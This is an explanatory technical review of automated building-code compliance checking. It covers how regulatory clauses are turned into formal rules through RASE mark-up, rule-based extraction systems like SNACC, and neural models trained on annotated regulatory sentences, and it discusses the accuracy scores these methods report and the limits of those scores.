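# How reliably language models turn building regulations into machine-checkable rules

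## How a building regulation becomes a computer check

Building regulations set minimum standards, such as how wide an exit must be, how long a beam must withstand fire, and how steep a ramp may be. Governments and standards bodies write them as prose, tables and diagrams for people to read, and officials check designs against them largely by hand. Baimuratov and Turygin note in *Representing Normative Regulations in OWL DL for Automated Compliance Checking* that a round of review can take several weeks, and that different departments often reach different conclusions about the same plans.

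Automated compliance checking (ACC) uses software to test a building design against the regulations. *A Knowledge Representation Approach in BIM Rule Requirement Analysis* (Solihin and Eastman, 2016) traces the research back to the 1960s, when the engineer Steven Fenves recast structural codes as decision tables. Software cannot run a paragraph of prose, so somebody first has to turn each clause into a formal rule, keeping its conditions, exceptions and references to other clauses. Experts have done most of that work by hand. In recent years researchers have tried using large language models for it. These are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT series, that learn patterns from very large collections of text and can write text or code on instruction. Whether an architect or an official can rely on the check depends on how often the resulting rules are right and which clauses they get wrong.

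Software can handle a building's design more easily than the law. A building information model (BIM) is a digital model of a building whose objects, such as doors, walls and rooms, carry data. Its open file format is Industry Foundation Classes (IFC), which the industry body buildingSMART maintains as an international standard. The current edition, ISO's *Industry Foundation Classes (IFC) for data sharing* (2024), also covers bridges, roads, railways and ports. An IFC file is usually a plain-text list of objects. Each object has a type, such as IfcDoor or IfcSpace (a room), and a unique identifier, so a program can name the exact door that fails a check. Named property sets hold further data, such as a door's fire rating.

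### The four steps

Eastman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Automatic rule-based checking of building designs*, surveyed five industrial checking systems, all of which took IFC models as input, and divided the work into four stages. Researchers still use the division. For a rule that every classroom must be at least 3 m high, it runs like this:

1. Rule interpretation. A person or a program turns the text into a rule that a computer can run: for every room of type "classroom", height ≥ 3.0 m.
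2. Building model preparation. Somebody makes explicit what the model holds only implicitly. If the designer named a room "Year 4 South", it needs the label "classroom" before the rule can find it.
3. Rule execution. The program applies the rule to the objects in the model, either by comparing stored values or by calculating from the geometry.
4. Reporting. The program lists the objects that comply and those that do not.

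Interpretation is the step that depends most on human judgement. Solihin and Eastman, drawing on Singapore's national checking system, CORENET ePlanCheck, estimate that it takes up to 30% of the time needed to implement a rule. Analysts on the project interviewed the officials responsible for each code and recorded their reading of the clauses, with diagrams, unstated assumptions and exceptions. The programmers did not take part directly in the interpretation, and some meaning was lost when work passed from analysts to developers and from developers to testers. Some rules were revised several times because reviewers read them differently. Errors at this stage are hard to catch later because a program will still run when a rule is wrong.

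Developers of early systems wrote the rules directly into the checking program. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) describes the resulting systems as opaque and difficult to modify. The alternative is to first translate the legal text into an intermediate representation, a structured form that an expert can read and correct before the checking code runs. LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules, and SHACL, a language for stating constraints on data, can both serve as this representation.

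### The parts of a rule

Most clauses contain a condition that determines when the rule applies and a requirement that must then be met. Baimuratov and Turygin analyse a clause that requires classrooms to be at least 3.0 m high in school buildings for no more than 300 students. The condition covers the building's capacity and the type of room, and the requirement is the minimum height. A classroom of any height in a school for 500 students passes, because the rule does not apply to it.

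Sentences do not always separate the condition from the requirement. Another of their examples requires beams to have a rating of R15 in buildings whose fire resistance is of grade III. The sentence gives the building's grade after "if" but does not mention beams until after "then". Half of the condition is therefore in what looks like the requirement, and the annotator has to join the two halves before the rule makes sense.

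An exception lifts or changes the requirement in certain cases. Clause 5.2 of the Norwegian accessibility standard NS 11001-1, a test case in Hjelseth and Nisbet's *Capturing Normative Constraints by Use of the Semantic Mark-up RASE Methodology* (2011), contains an exception and sentences with different kinds of legal force. An access route "shall not be steeper than 1:20" (a prohibition) and must have a clear width of at least 1.8 m (an obligation). The exception is that over distances of less than 3 m "it may be steeper", up to 1:12 (a permission).

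A program can check a prohibition as an obligation with the comparison reversed, so "the slope must not be steeper than 1:20" becomes "the slope must be 1:20 or gentler". A permission, such as one that lets short ramps be steeper, cannot be violated. It only relaxes the requirement before it, and a program that treats it as a separate rule will still fail every short ramp steeper than 1:20.

RASE, the method that Hjelseth and Nisbet apply to this clause, is named after its four labels: requirement, applicability, selection and exception. The user highlights phrases in the text and gives each one a label. Requirement marks what "shall" or "must" be true. Applicability marks phrases that narrow the scope, such as "external" in "external windows". Selection marks alternatives that widen the scope; for example, the slope limit covers a route if it is for pedestrians or for wheelchair users. Exception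 marks "unless" and its equivalents. The user then records each highlighted phrase as an object, a property, a comparison and a target value.

The labels combine in a fixed way. An object complies if it falls outside the applicability, or matches none of the selections, or meets an exception, or satisfies all the requirements. The slope rule therefore passes anything that

- is not an access route, or
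- serves neither pedestrians nor wheelchair users, or
- is no steeper than 1:20, or
- is shorter than 3 m and no steeper than 1:12.

Small errors are easy to make even here. The published table gives the minimum width of 1.8 m as "more than" 1.8 m. Read strictly, that fails a route exactly 1.8 m wide, which the standard allows.

Hjelseth and Nisbet tried RASE on the Norwegian clause, a table from Dubai's building regulations and a paragraph of the US courts design guide. They turned the mark-up back into prose, compared it with the original and reported that every clause had been handled. They report no score and no test of whether two people would mark up the same clause the same way. Later work made the scheme stricter and connected it to software. In *Presentations of RASE Knowledge Mark-up*, Nisbet, Ma and Aksenova (2022) describe it as a formally defined mark-up for text and tables that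 subject experts can apply themselves. In *Semantic rules for generating SPARQL from semantic mark-up*, Nisbet and Zhang convert marked-up documents into SPARQL, a query language for databases, so that experts can review a rule separately from the program that runs it.

### One clause, worked through

The following clause is invented. It comes from no real code, but it packs the usual difficulties into one sentence.

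> Doors on an escape route shall be at least 900 mm wide, except that 800 mm is sufficient where the room is sprinklered and holds fewer than 50 people, unless the room is in a hospital.

The condition is that the door stands on an escape route, and the requirement is 900 mm. The words from "except" onwards relax the requirement to 800 mm, but only if the room has sprinklers and holds fewer than 50 people. "Unless" then cancels the relaxation. It does not cancel the original requirement, so a hospital door goes back to 900 mm. A clause like this, with a condition or exception inside another condition or exception, is a nested clause. As logic:

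For every door on an escape route:

- if the room is sprinklered AND holds fewer than 50 people AND is NOT in a hospital, width ≥ 800 mm;
- otherwise, width ≥ 900 mm.

A logician might write the same rule on one line. Let *w* be the width in millimetres, *n* the number of people, *S* "sprinklered" and *H* "in a hospital". Then each escape-route door must satisfy

*w* ≥ 900 ∨ (*w* ≥ 800 ∧ *S* ∧ *n* < 50 ∧ ¬*H*)

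where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The two versions look different and always give the same answer. A few rooms show how the parts interact:

| Room | Sprinklered | People | In a hospital | Minimum door width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | yes | 30 | no | 800 mm |
| Office | no | 30 | no | 900 mm |
| Meeting room | yes | 50 | no | 900 mm |
| Waiting room | yes | 30 | yes | 900 mm |

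The meeting room misses the relaxation by one person, since 50 is not fewer than 50.

In RASE, "on an escape route" is an applicability and "at least 900 mm wide" is a requirement. The rest of the rule is an exception block containing two applicabilities (sprinklered, fewer than 50 people), a requirement of 800 mm, and a further exception for hospitals.

To run the rule, a program also needs facts about the building, which buildingSMART's IFC supplies unevenly. Sprinklers are simple, because *Pset_SpaceFireSafetyRequirements* gives each room a true-or-false field for sprinkler protection. *Pset_DoorCommon* has a field for doors that serve as an exit in case of fire, but a designer may not tick it for a door halfway along the escape route. For the number of people, *Pset_SpaceOccupancyRequirements* has the number that the activity in the room requires and a separate peak figure, but neither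 is quite the number the room "holds". The same set has a text label for the type of occupancy, but a canteen inside a hospital could well be labelled as a canteen. The width stored in *IfcDoor* is that of the door opening, and the designer may leave it blank. The rule's wording is also unclear, because a door usually has a room on either side and "the room" could be either of them.

### What makes real clauses hard

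Exceptions are hard to turn into rules, and exceptions to exceptions, like the hospital phrase above, are harder. For example, the courts design guide requires a judge's robing room to have access from the restricted corridors, but says in a parenthesis that the room is needed only if the judge's chambers are not close to the courtroom. Hjelseth and Nisbet, who designed the scheme, call the access requirements for this room particularly subtle, and despite their careful reading they get them wrong in their own reconstruction. Their logic passes a robing room if it has restricted access or if the robing room itself, rather than the chambers, is close to the courtroom. Because the guide also puts the robing room near the courtroom, the access requirement no longer has any effect.

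The words "and" and "or" in a regulation do not always match the logical operators AND and OR. A Singapore clause forbids discharge pipes in hazardous places, such as "above any portable water storage tank and electrical transformer/ switchgear". Read literally, "and" would forbid a pipe only if it ran above both. Solihin and Eastman's version of the rule uses OR, so a pipe above any one of them fails. They also check for tanks of potable (drinking) water, although the clause as they print it has "portable", an error that a human reader corrects without noticing.

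Drafters often put a phrase at the head of a list that applies to every item in it. The courts guide opens a list with ancillary spaces "located near the district courtroom" and then names conference rooms, the robing room, the jury suite and holding cells, each with its own access requirement. Each item needs its own rule, and each rule must include the opening phrase. A heading can also apply to everything below it, as the words "access route" do in the title of the clause in the Norwegian standard.

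Many clauses are incomplete without another document. Kruiper, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report in *A platform-based Natural Language processing-driven strategy for digitalising regulatory compliance processes* that in 2020 the 16 Approved Documents, the official guidance to England's Building Regulations, referred to nearly 500 standards, 85 other government guidance documents and 176 pieces of industry guidance. Tables pose a similar problem, because a cell can't be interpreted without its row and column headings. Dubai's table of minimum room sizes gives a floor area and a shortest side for six kinds of space, which makes twelve separate tests, and the text underneath adds an exception for service rooms. Hjelseth and Nisbet also had to contact the building authority about a confusion between the use of a building and the use of a space.

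Some terms are undefined. For example, client and designer may have to negotiate what "near" means in the courts guide. Hjelseth and Nisbet separate such cases from clauses with clear measurements, which the user can mark up directly. A badly drafted clause can be rewritten first, though the check then tests the rewritten clause, not the original. A professional judges whether a solution meets a general principle, such as being environmentally friendly. Kruiper and colleagues add that the regulations use terms inconsistently and that building control bodies, and individuals within them, interpret the same text differently, so there is not always a correct interpretation to copy.

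Finally, a clause may depend on a property that no one has entered in the building model, such as the usable width of an open door. Coll, in *IfcDoor and IfcWindow*, a post on buildingSMART's user forum, asked for a clear-width field on doors because the width could not be worked out from the existing fields. Another user replied by pointing to the data on door panels. Clause 1005.2 of the International Building Code, a model code from the United States, is harder to check. It limits how far doors, handrails and trim may intrude on an exit path, and Solihin and Eastman split it into three rules. One of them forbids a door in any position from taking up more than half the required width. To check that rule, a program has to find the rooms that empty into the path, add up their occupants, calculate the exit width those people need, model the swing of the door and measure the remaining width.

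Solihin and Eastman sort rules into four classes by this kind of demand. Class 1 rules need one or a few values already in the model, such as the name of a room. Class 2 rules need simple derived values. The pipe clause belongs here because the program must construct a box below the pipe and check what falls inside it. Class 3 rules, like the door-swing rule, need new geometry and data structures. Class 4 rules require proof that a solution works. The classes depend more on data and computation than on grammar, so a class 1 rule can still come from a very convoluted sentence.

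### Prompting, fine-tuning and scores

Researchers commonly get an existing language model to write rules in two ways. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples, such as three clauses with their correct RASE mark-up, followed by the clause to translate, here the door clause. Prompting with one example is called one-shot, and prompting with none is called zero-shot. Fine-tuning instead changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task, and needs a larger set of clauses that experts have already translated.

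Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Building Information Modeling Compliance Check through a Large Language Model*, used few-shot prompting because it greatly reduces the need for annotated data. They wrote that language models in this field struggle with nested clauses and conditional statements, and that an earlier study of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had kept mainly to fairly simple texts. Models have improved a great deal since then.

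Most of the results are precision, recall and F1 scores. Suppose a building has 100 doors, and 10 are too narrow for the escape-route clause. A check flags 8 doors, and 6 of them are too narrow.

- Precision is the share of outputs that are right: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Recall is the share of right answers that the check found: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

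The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. A check that flagged all 100 doors would have 100% recall but 10% precision, so its F1 would be only 18%.

In a building check, the two doors wrongly flagged are false fails, meaning compliant designs reported as violations, and they lower precision. The four narrow doors that the check missed are false passes, meaning violations reported as compliant, and they lower recall. A false fail wastes someone's time, while a false pass can leave a violation in the finished building. Fuchs and colleagues score checks this way, comparing the identifiers of the elements that a check returns with those of the elements that actually break the rule.

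Many other studies apply the same arithmetic to words, labels or fragments of a rule, comparing them with a reference version that an expert wrote. The score then measures how similar the texts are, so a rule that works can score low. Solihin and Eastman show two forms of the pipe rule: one starts from every pipe and looks down for tanks and transformers, and the other starts from the tanks and transformers, which are fewer, and looks up for pipes. Both look for the same conflict, but a comparison of their text would find many differences. A faulty rule can also score high. The door clause has six phrases to capture: the escape route, 900 mm, 800 mm, sprinklers, fewer than 50 people, and the hospital. A model that gets five right and omits the hospital scores 100% on precision, 83% on recall and 91% on F1, but its rule wrongly passes an 800 mm door in a hospital.

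## Hand-written extraction rules on the International Building Code

In the early 2010s Nora El-Gohary and a doctoral student, Jiansong Zhang, built a system at the University of Illinois that automatically translated sentences of the International Building Code into logic. It used several hundred hand-written patterns, each pairing a sequence of words with a fixed action. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, review it among the methods that came before large language models, but still quote its scores, which are the baseline for later work. Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Automated Code Compliance Checking in the Construction Domain* (2015), describes each step and reports the number of errors.

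### From words to slots

Zhang dealt only with quantitative requirements, which compare an attribute of a building part with a number. One of the shortest is "Courts shall not be less than 3 feet in width," where a court is an open-air space with building walls around it.

The program first labels each word by its part of speech. "Courts" is a plural noun, "shall" is a modal verb and "3" is a number. It reduces words to their dictionary form, so "courts" becomes "court", and groups them into phrases. It uses short word lists to mark "not" as a negation, "less than" as a comparison and "feet" as a unit.

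It then looks the words up in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the field. Zhang's had 360 concepts arranged in a hierarchy, in which an exterior foundation wall is a kind of foundation wall, which is a kind of wall. A single pattern for "building element" can therefore match every kind of building element in the hierarchy. On one section of the code, adding the ontology to the grammatical labels raised precision from 85% to 96% and recall from 81% to 92%.

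The extraction rules search for sequences of these labels and copy what they find into nine slots. For the court sentence, six slots are filled:

- subject: court
- attribute to check: width
- legal force: obligation (from "shall")
- comparison: greater than or equal to (from "not less than")
- value: 3
- unit: feet

The other three stay empty. They are for restrictions on the subject, restrictions on the quantity, and verbs such as "provide" or "increase" that change what the number means.

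The program fills the easy slots first, starting with numbers and units, and leaves restrictions until last. Zhang also tried patterns that captured a whole sentence at once, which required 87 patterns instead of 50. Recall on the main slots fell from 95.2% to 67.4%, because the program could miss an entire requirement if it failed to recognise one piece.

Zhang wrote conflict resolution rules for cases where the patterns find too many candidates for a slot, or none. The phrase "not less than 70 inches above the drain inlet" contains two possible comparisons, and the rule selects "not less than" over "above". Another provision requires the clear space outside an opening to "be" one and a half times the opening's depth without stating a comparison, so the program assumes a minimum. That is sensible for a space, but it would be wrong if a drafter had used the same wording to set a maximum.

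Zhang wrote the rules from 304 sentences in Chapters 12 and 23 of the 2006 code and tested them on Chapter 19 of the 2009 edition, which covers concrete. Five people, including Zhang, marked up the test sentences by hand. Any two of them agreed on about 90% of the items on average, and they settled their differences by majority or discussion. The resulting reference set had 522 items. The program extracted 509, of which 493 were correct, giving a precision of 96.9% and a recall of 94.4%.

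The program did worst on the slot for restrictions on the subject, where it found 15 of 18. This slot often contains conditions. In one provision on small houses, the program missed the phrase "constructed with stud-bearing walls". Omitting such a phrase extends the rule to buildings it was not meant to cover, which causes a false fail if the rule is a requirement and a false pass if it is an exception.

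The scoring was also lenient in places. When the text had "at or above" and the program extracted only "above", Zhang counted the comparison as half right. A program running that rule would reject a design exactly at the limit, which the building code allows.

### From slots to a logic clause

The next stage turns the labelled pieces into Prolog, a programming language for logic. Zhang wrote 297 mapping rules for it, each linking a sequence of labels to a piece of logic. The rule for the court sentence expects a subject, a modal verb, a negation, "be", a comparison, a value, a unit, a preposition and an attribute, in that order. Tidied up slightly, the result is:

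```
compliant_width_of_court(Court) :-
    court(Court), width(Width), has(Court, Width),
    greater_than_or_equal(Width, quantity(3, feet)).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and each comma means "and". A court's width complies if the thing is a court, it has a width, and the width is at least 3 feet.

Nine more conflict rules correct the labels before the mapping starts. The program may label "exterior basement wall" as one subject and then label "exterior", "basement" and "wall" separately, so one rule deletes the separate labels. Another handles the word "with", which usually marks the start of a new clause. In "wall segments with a horizontal length-to-thickness ratio less than 2.5", "with" only attaches a property to the wall, so the rule relabels it as a preposition.

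On Chapter 19, the program generated 1,936 logic elements, such as "court(Court)" or "has(Court, Width)". Of these, 1,901 were correct, and the reference set had 1,919, so precision was 98.2% and recall 99.1%. But an average clause had about 31 elements, and 21 of the chapter's 66 requirements had at least one error.

### Long sentences, from the top or from the bottom

Most provisions are longer than the one about courts. In *Handling Sentence Complexity in Information Extraction for Automated Compliance Checking in Construction*, Zhang and El-Gohary (2013) compared two ways of dealing with the longer ones.

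The top-down method starts with the whole sentence. It extracts the essential items (subject, attribute, comparison, value and unit), then each qualifying phrase in one piece, and finally breaks those phrases into concepts and relations. This works only if each qualifying phrase is where the patterns specify. For example, the code requires courts "having windows opening on opposite sides" to be at least 6 feet wide, and the top-down patterns match that phrase only after the word "courts". If a drafter moved it to the front of the sentence, the program would not extract it.

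The bottom-up method starts with single terms. The program lists them in order and works from left to right through short runs of no more than six, writing a piece of logic for each run. Zhang and El-Gohary call this "consume and generate". One provision requires a dwelling unit to have "a living room of not less than 220 square feet of floor area". The program processes it like this:

1. It matches "unit", "have" and "living room", and records that the unit has a living room.
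2. It moves on to "of", "not less than", "220", "square feet", "of" and "floor area". These match the end of a pattern that should begin with a subject.
3. It looks back one term, finds "living room", and records that the living room has a floor area of at least 220 square feet.

A program that looks back through the sentence attaches the 220 square feet to the living room, while one that always takes the first noun would attach it to the whole unit.

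On 57 sentences from Chapter 12 of the 2006 code, the bottom-up method reached an F1 of 0.962 with 81 rules, and the top-down method reached 0.939 with 43. Zhang and El-Gohary scored the methods against different answer keys, with 1,393 logic elements for bottom-up and 1,145 for top-down, so the scores are only roughly comparable. They do not name a separate chapter used to develop the rules, and Zhang's dissertation later used Chapter 12 for development. The scores may therefore partly reflect testing on sentences that the rules were written to fit.

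Both methods still had trouble with nested lists. One provision covers floors and ceilings "between dwelling units or between a dwelling unit and a public or service area". The first "or" separates two situations, the "and" goes with the second "between", and the last "or" joins two kinds of area. The program could handle "and" and "or" only when they joined words or phrases of the same grammatical kind. The bottom-up method had higher precision on concepts (99.7%) than on the relations between them (93.8%).

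One mapping rule in the dissertation marks the word "except" as the start of an exception. Zhang reported separate scores for concepts and relations but not for sentences with exceptions, so the results do not show how often the program got those sentences right.

### From logic to violations

Zhang assembled the parts into a prototype called SNACC (Semantic Natural Language Processing-based Automated Compliance Checking). It converts an IFC file into facts in the same form as the rules. For example, a court 2.5 feet wide becomes four facts: there is a court, there is a width, the court has that width, and the width measures 2.5 feet. The Prolog system can't prove that the court complies, because 2.5 feet is less than the required 3 feet, so it reports a violation with the number of the provision and the value needed to fix it.

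Zhang took a public sample model of a two-storey duplex and added data for every quantitative requirement in Chapter 19, some compliant and some not. The resulting model contained 79 violations. With hand-written logic rules, the system found all 79 and raised no false alarms. With the rules that the program had generated from the text, it reported 89 violations, of which 78 were real, giving a recall of 98.7% and a precision of 87.6%.

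At those rates, the system would find 987 of 1,000 real violations and raise about 140 false alarms. The recall figure is based on 79 violations, of which the system missed one. Zhang's 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 93.2% to 99.8%, or 2 to 68 missed violations per 1,000. The number of false alarms also depends on how many compliant elements the system checks. For one provision on the height, thickness and fill of a wall, Zhang created five sets of data, four of which contained a violation. Most elements in an ordinary design comply, so the same faulty rules would probably raise many more false alarms for each real violation.

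With 21 faulty requirements, it may seem odd that the system missed only one violation. The explanation is a choice about what the program does when it cannot prove anything. Zhang tested two options with the same extraction method:

| | Report a violation unless the element provably complies | Report a violation only if a rule proves one |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the model | 79 | 79 |
| Reported | 89 | 62 |
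| Correctly reported | 78 | 61 |
| False fails | 11 | 1 |
| False passes | 1 | 18 |
| Precision | 87.6% | 98.4% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 77.2% |

Suppose the program misreads the court rule so that it depends on a relation that no court in the model has. Under the first option, every court then fails, including those that are wide enough. Under the second, no court matches the description of a violation, so a narrow court goes unreported. Zhang chose the first option to reduce false passes, but it gives little protection when the program misreads the comparison or the number itself.

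Without a safeguard, the first option would count every gap in the model as a violation. SNACC therefore runs the court rule only if the model contains a court with a width. If a court has no recorded width, SNACC reports no result for it, and the designer may assume it passed.

### Why the scores were high

In the three chapters that Zhang used, 41% of the requirements were quantitative. These follow a regular form, and Zhang based the slots on it. A program collected every sentence containing a number, and people then removed the irrelevant ones. The method did not cover tables or figures.

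The vocabulary also suited the test. Zhang designed the ontology to cover Chapter 19 as well as the two development chapters. Zhang also added the test data in an extended version of IFC that had the code's terms as object types, including one for exterior basement walls. An ordinary IFC file has no such type, so someone would have to work out which walls qualify. Zhang traced all the errors to the reading of the code rather than the building model, but that model already used the code's vocabulary.

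Other clauses would have needed other patterns. For example, an efficiency dwelling unit must have a separate bathroom with a water closet, a lavatory and a bathtub or shower. Zhang calls this an existential requirement. It has no quantity to compare, so the value and unit slots do not apply. The program must check that certain objects exist, where they are, and which are alternatives. Zhang expected such clauses to be no harder than quantitative ones but did not test them.

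Some quantitative clauses did not fit the program's patterns either. One limits the fly ash and similar materials in concrete to percentages set out in ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's structural code. The program had no pattern for "the percentages of the total weight of cementitious materials" and failed to extract it. Even with a correct extraction, the limit itself would have had to come from ACI 318.

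Zhang tested the extraction rules, unchanged, on a specification for grounding rods in traffic cabinets and got an F1 of 91.1%, so the rules worked to some extent beyond building codes. However, that text had no restrictions on the subject, the slot where the rules performed worst in Chapter 19.

### More rules, and people to correct them

Each new chapter contained phrasings that the existing patterns did not cover. Xue and Zhang (2022), in *Regulatory information transformation ruleset expansion to support automated building code compliance checking*, developed a procedure for adding rules one at a time until the set captured everything in a sample chapter. Each new rule had to produce only the intended logic and apply at least twice in the sample. One added rule handles the phrase "equipped throughout with", which attaches a condition, such as having a sprinkler system, to a building.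 Extending the ruleset from Chapter 19 of the 2009 code to Chapters 5 and 10 of the 2015 edition required 64 rules beyond the original 306. The expanded set still made errors on the chapter held back for testing.

Part of the problem was the first step, labelling each word's part of speech. Xue, in *Natural Language Processing-Based Automated Information Extraction From Building Codes*, found that 89.13% of these labels were correct in building codes, and that correction rules raised the figure to 96.85%. Every later pattern depends on these labels, so a single wrong one can stop a pattern from matching.

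Wu, Xue and Zhang (2023), in *Invariant Signature, Logic Reasoning, and Semantic Natural Language Processing*, rebuilt the system around human correction as I-SNACC. The program still generates the logic rules, but a specialist then edits them. The software checks each edited rule for syntax and for missing links between its conditions. To find missing links, it treats each condition as a point, joins points that share a variable, and warns the user if the points fall into separate groups. For example, an early version of a rule setting the number of exits a room needs for the people in it lacked the condition tying the exits to the room, so it would have applied to every exit in the building. The check can catch a missing link of this kind but not a wrong number.

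I-SNACC also fills gaps in the building model. It infers some facts from geometry, such as which door is the main entrance, and prompts the user for those it cannot infer. Wu and colleagues wrote 14 further relations by hand, including one that tests whether a door lies within a dwelling unit.

Wu and colleagues developed the system on models of a restaurant, a warehouse and a convenience store, each with 20 planted violations of Chapter 10, which covers escape routes. The system found 31 of the 60 violations before any manual corrections. The researchers then corrected it until it found all of them. On two buildings they had kept aside, a fast-food restaurant and a hotel, it found all 40 violations and raised two false alarms, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 95.2%. Both false alarms came from interior doors in the hotel that the system had treated as exits.

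These scores are higher than SNACC's, but people had corrected I-SNACC's rules before the test, whereas the program had generated SNACC's rules with no human editing. Development took 13 minutes per violation, compared with 24 minutes when people wrote everything by hand. Wu and colleagues expected specialists to keep editing the rules for the foreseeable future, because the software's ability to interpret building codes was too limited. El-Gohary, meanwhile, had turned to neural networks that learn the hierarchy within a sentence from annotated examples.

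## Models trained on annotated regulatory sentences

Hand-written patterns miss any phrasing that their author did not foresee. Instead, people can label the important words in a few hundred sentences, and a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, can learn from those examples to label new ones. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary did this for building codes in *A deep neural network-based method for deep information extraction using transfer learning* (2021). Their network learned to find much the same items that the patterns had put into slots. (Ruichuan Zhang was a later student at Illinois, not the Jiansong Zhang who wrote the patterns.)

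### One labelled sentence

Hettiarachchi, Dridi and colleagues (2025), in *CODE-ACCORD*, published 862 labelled sentences from the building regulations of England and Finland for other researchers to train models on. Twelve annotators with backgrounds in computing or construction marked four types of entity:

- object: a thing that the requirement concerns, such as a window
- property: something about the object that has a size, such as its width
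- quality: a characteristic that has no number, such as "horizontal"
- value: a number or standard, such as "1,500 millimetres"

One of the sentences is "A fire door must be self-closing and self-bolting." With the labels that Hettiarachchi and colleagues give it, the sentence looks like this:

| A | fire | door | must | be | self-closing | and | self-bolting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-object | I-object | O | O | B-quality | O | B-quality |

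B marks the first word of an entity, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any entity. During training, the network gives each word a probability for every label, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters to make the annotators' labels more probable. After many passes over the examples, the network can label sentences that nobody has annotated.

Labels alone don't express a rule, so the annotators also linked pairs of entities with relations. "Necessity" links the fire door to "self-closing" and to "self-bolting". Five other relations are comparisons, such as "less-equal". "Part-of" and "not-part-of" record whether one thing belongs to another, "selection" limits the scope of an object or property, and "none" covers pairs with no connection. In RASE, by contrast, a selection widens the scope.

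In another sentence, the gradient of a passageway in an outdoor space "may not exceed five per cent". The annotators joined "gradient" to "five per cent" with "less-equal", and used "part-of" to join both "gradient" to "passageway" and "passageway" to "outdoor space". The link to "outdoor space" is the rule's condition, since the limit does not cover indoor passageways. Because both "part-of" links have the same label, a program that turns the labels into a rule has to work out which one is the condition.

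Exceptions are a bigger problem. In the invented escape-route clause, the door's width would have one "greater-equal" link to 900 mm and another to 800 mm. The scheme has no relation that connects one requirement to another, so the labels could not show that 800 mm is enough only in certain rooms, or that the hospital phrase cancels that exception.

### The sentences left out

Hettiarachchi and colleagues collected 33 documents and split them into 20,674 sentences. A keyword search for phrases such as "at least", "should be" and "must" found 5,043 of them, and a manual check for false matches left 4,459. Because the search included "should be" and "recommended", the collection covers softer requirements that Jiansong Zhang's patterns were not designed to handle. It omits four of England's Approved Documents, including those on drainage and combustion appliances, because their format was too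 awkward.

From the 4,459 sentences, the researchers kept only those that were self-contained, meaning that each expressed a complete rule. They excluded any that referred to another section or document, used "it" or "such" to refer to an earlier sentence, or contained vague or incomplete concepts.

| | Regulatory sentences | Self-contained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 3,695 | 963 | 26% |
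| Finland | 764 | 283 | 37% |
| Total | 4,459 | 1,246 | 28% |

The 862 labelled sentences are a random draw from the 1,246. The other 72% of regulatory sentences are left out, although a checking program needs them too. They probably include many exceptions, because drafters often put an exception in a separate sentence that refers back to the rule. For example, the Norwegian exception for short ramps, "it may be steeper", makes sense only to someone who knows that "it" is the access route.

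A fifth of the labelled sentences, about 172, are set aside for testing. Even a perfect score on them would only show how well a model labels clauses that stand alone, and most sentences in the regulations don't stand alone. Someone would also have to find the standalone clauses before using the model, which Hettiarachchi and colleagues did by hand.

The relation data could also overstate a model's accuracy. The researchers counted 8,104 unrelated pairs of entities within sentences and 3,329 related ones, but kept only 1,000 of the unrelated pairs to balance the categories. A model that found every true relation but also invented a link for one unrelated pair in ten would invent 100 links on the published dataset, for a precision of 97%. On all the pairs in the same sentences, it would invent about 810, and its precision would fall to 80%. Hettiarachchi and colleagues published no baseline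 scores, so later users have to choose whether to test on the balanced dataset or on all the pairs.

### How far annotators agree

Two or three people labelled each sentence independently. On average, an annotator marked only 37% of another's entities in the same way, and the highest figure was 66%. Both the label and the exact words had to match, so marking "fire door" where another annotator marked only "door" counted as a disagreement. Three experts in the field then settled the differences, so a model trained on the result learns their conventions. Hettiarachchi and colleagues did not measure agreement on relations, which they found harder to annotate.

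This labour limits the size of every dataset in the field. Kruiper, Sadeghineko and colleagues (2021) marked only the terms in each sentence, without working out the full rule, because this made training data relatively easy to produce. They annotated 200 sentences. Relations are also harder for models to extract. *Extracting Structured Requirements from Unstructured Building Technical Specifications for Building Information Modeling* (2025) reports an F1 above 90% for entities and above 80% for relations in French project specifications.

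### Splitting a sentence into linked units

Weist, Pfenning and Rogalski (2026), in *Turning Construction Checklists into Machine-Readable Inspection Schema*, say that models of this type still have a critical limitation, in that they can tag a wall but struggle to build hierarchical relations between objects. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary had already worked on this problem in *Hierarchical representation and deep learning-based method for automatically transforming textual building codes* (2022), where they split each sentence into requirement units. A unit is a single simple statement about a subject, an attribute or both, such as "the door is at least 900 mm wide". Restrictions and exceptions become separate units, linked to the units they restrict or override.

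Links can represent an exception to an exception because a link can lead to any unit. In the escape-route clause, the 800 mm unit would be an exception to the 900 mm unit, and the hospital unit an exception to the 800 mm unit.

To find the units, the network predicts a link from each word to another word in the sentence. Some links join words within a term, such as "building" and "height", while others join terms within a unit or one unit to the next. One word in each sentence is the root. A program starts there and follows the links, putting words into the same unit until it reaches a link to a new one.

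Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary took 600 sentences from the International Building Code, the International Energy Conservation Code, the US accessibility standards and local amendments. Four experts labelled all of them, initially agreeing at 80% F1, and then resolved their differences. The researchers used 540 sentences for training and tuning and 60 for testing.

To get more out of so few examples, they added 20,000 unlabelled sentences and fragments. For these, the training program removed the words before or after a given word and adjusted the network so that its prediction from the shortened text came closer to its prediction from the full text. This taught the network to use context from either side.

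| Training text | Words with the right link |
|---|---|
| Labelled sentences only | 83.8% |
| Plus unlabelled news text | 85.1% |
| Plus unlabelled regulatory text | 87.2% |

A link counts as correct only if both its target word and its type are correct. The best result was 88.0%, according to the article's conclusion. The network did worst on the energy code, at 83.4%. Ruichuan Zhang and El-Gohary attribute this to unfamiliar terms such as "R-30", an insulation rating.

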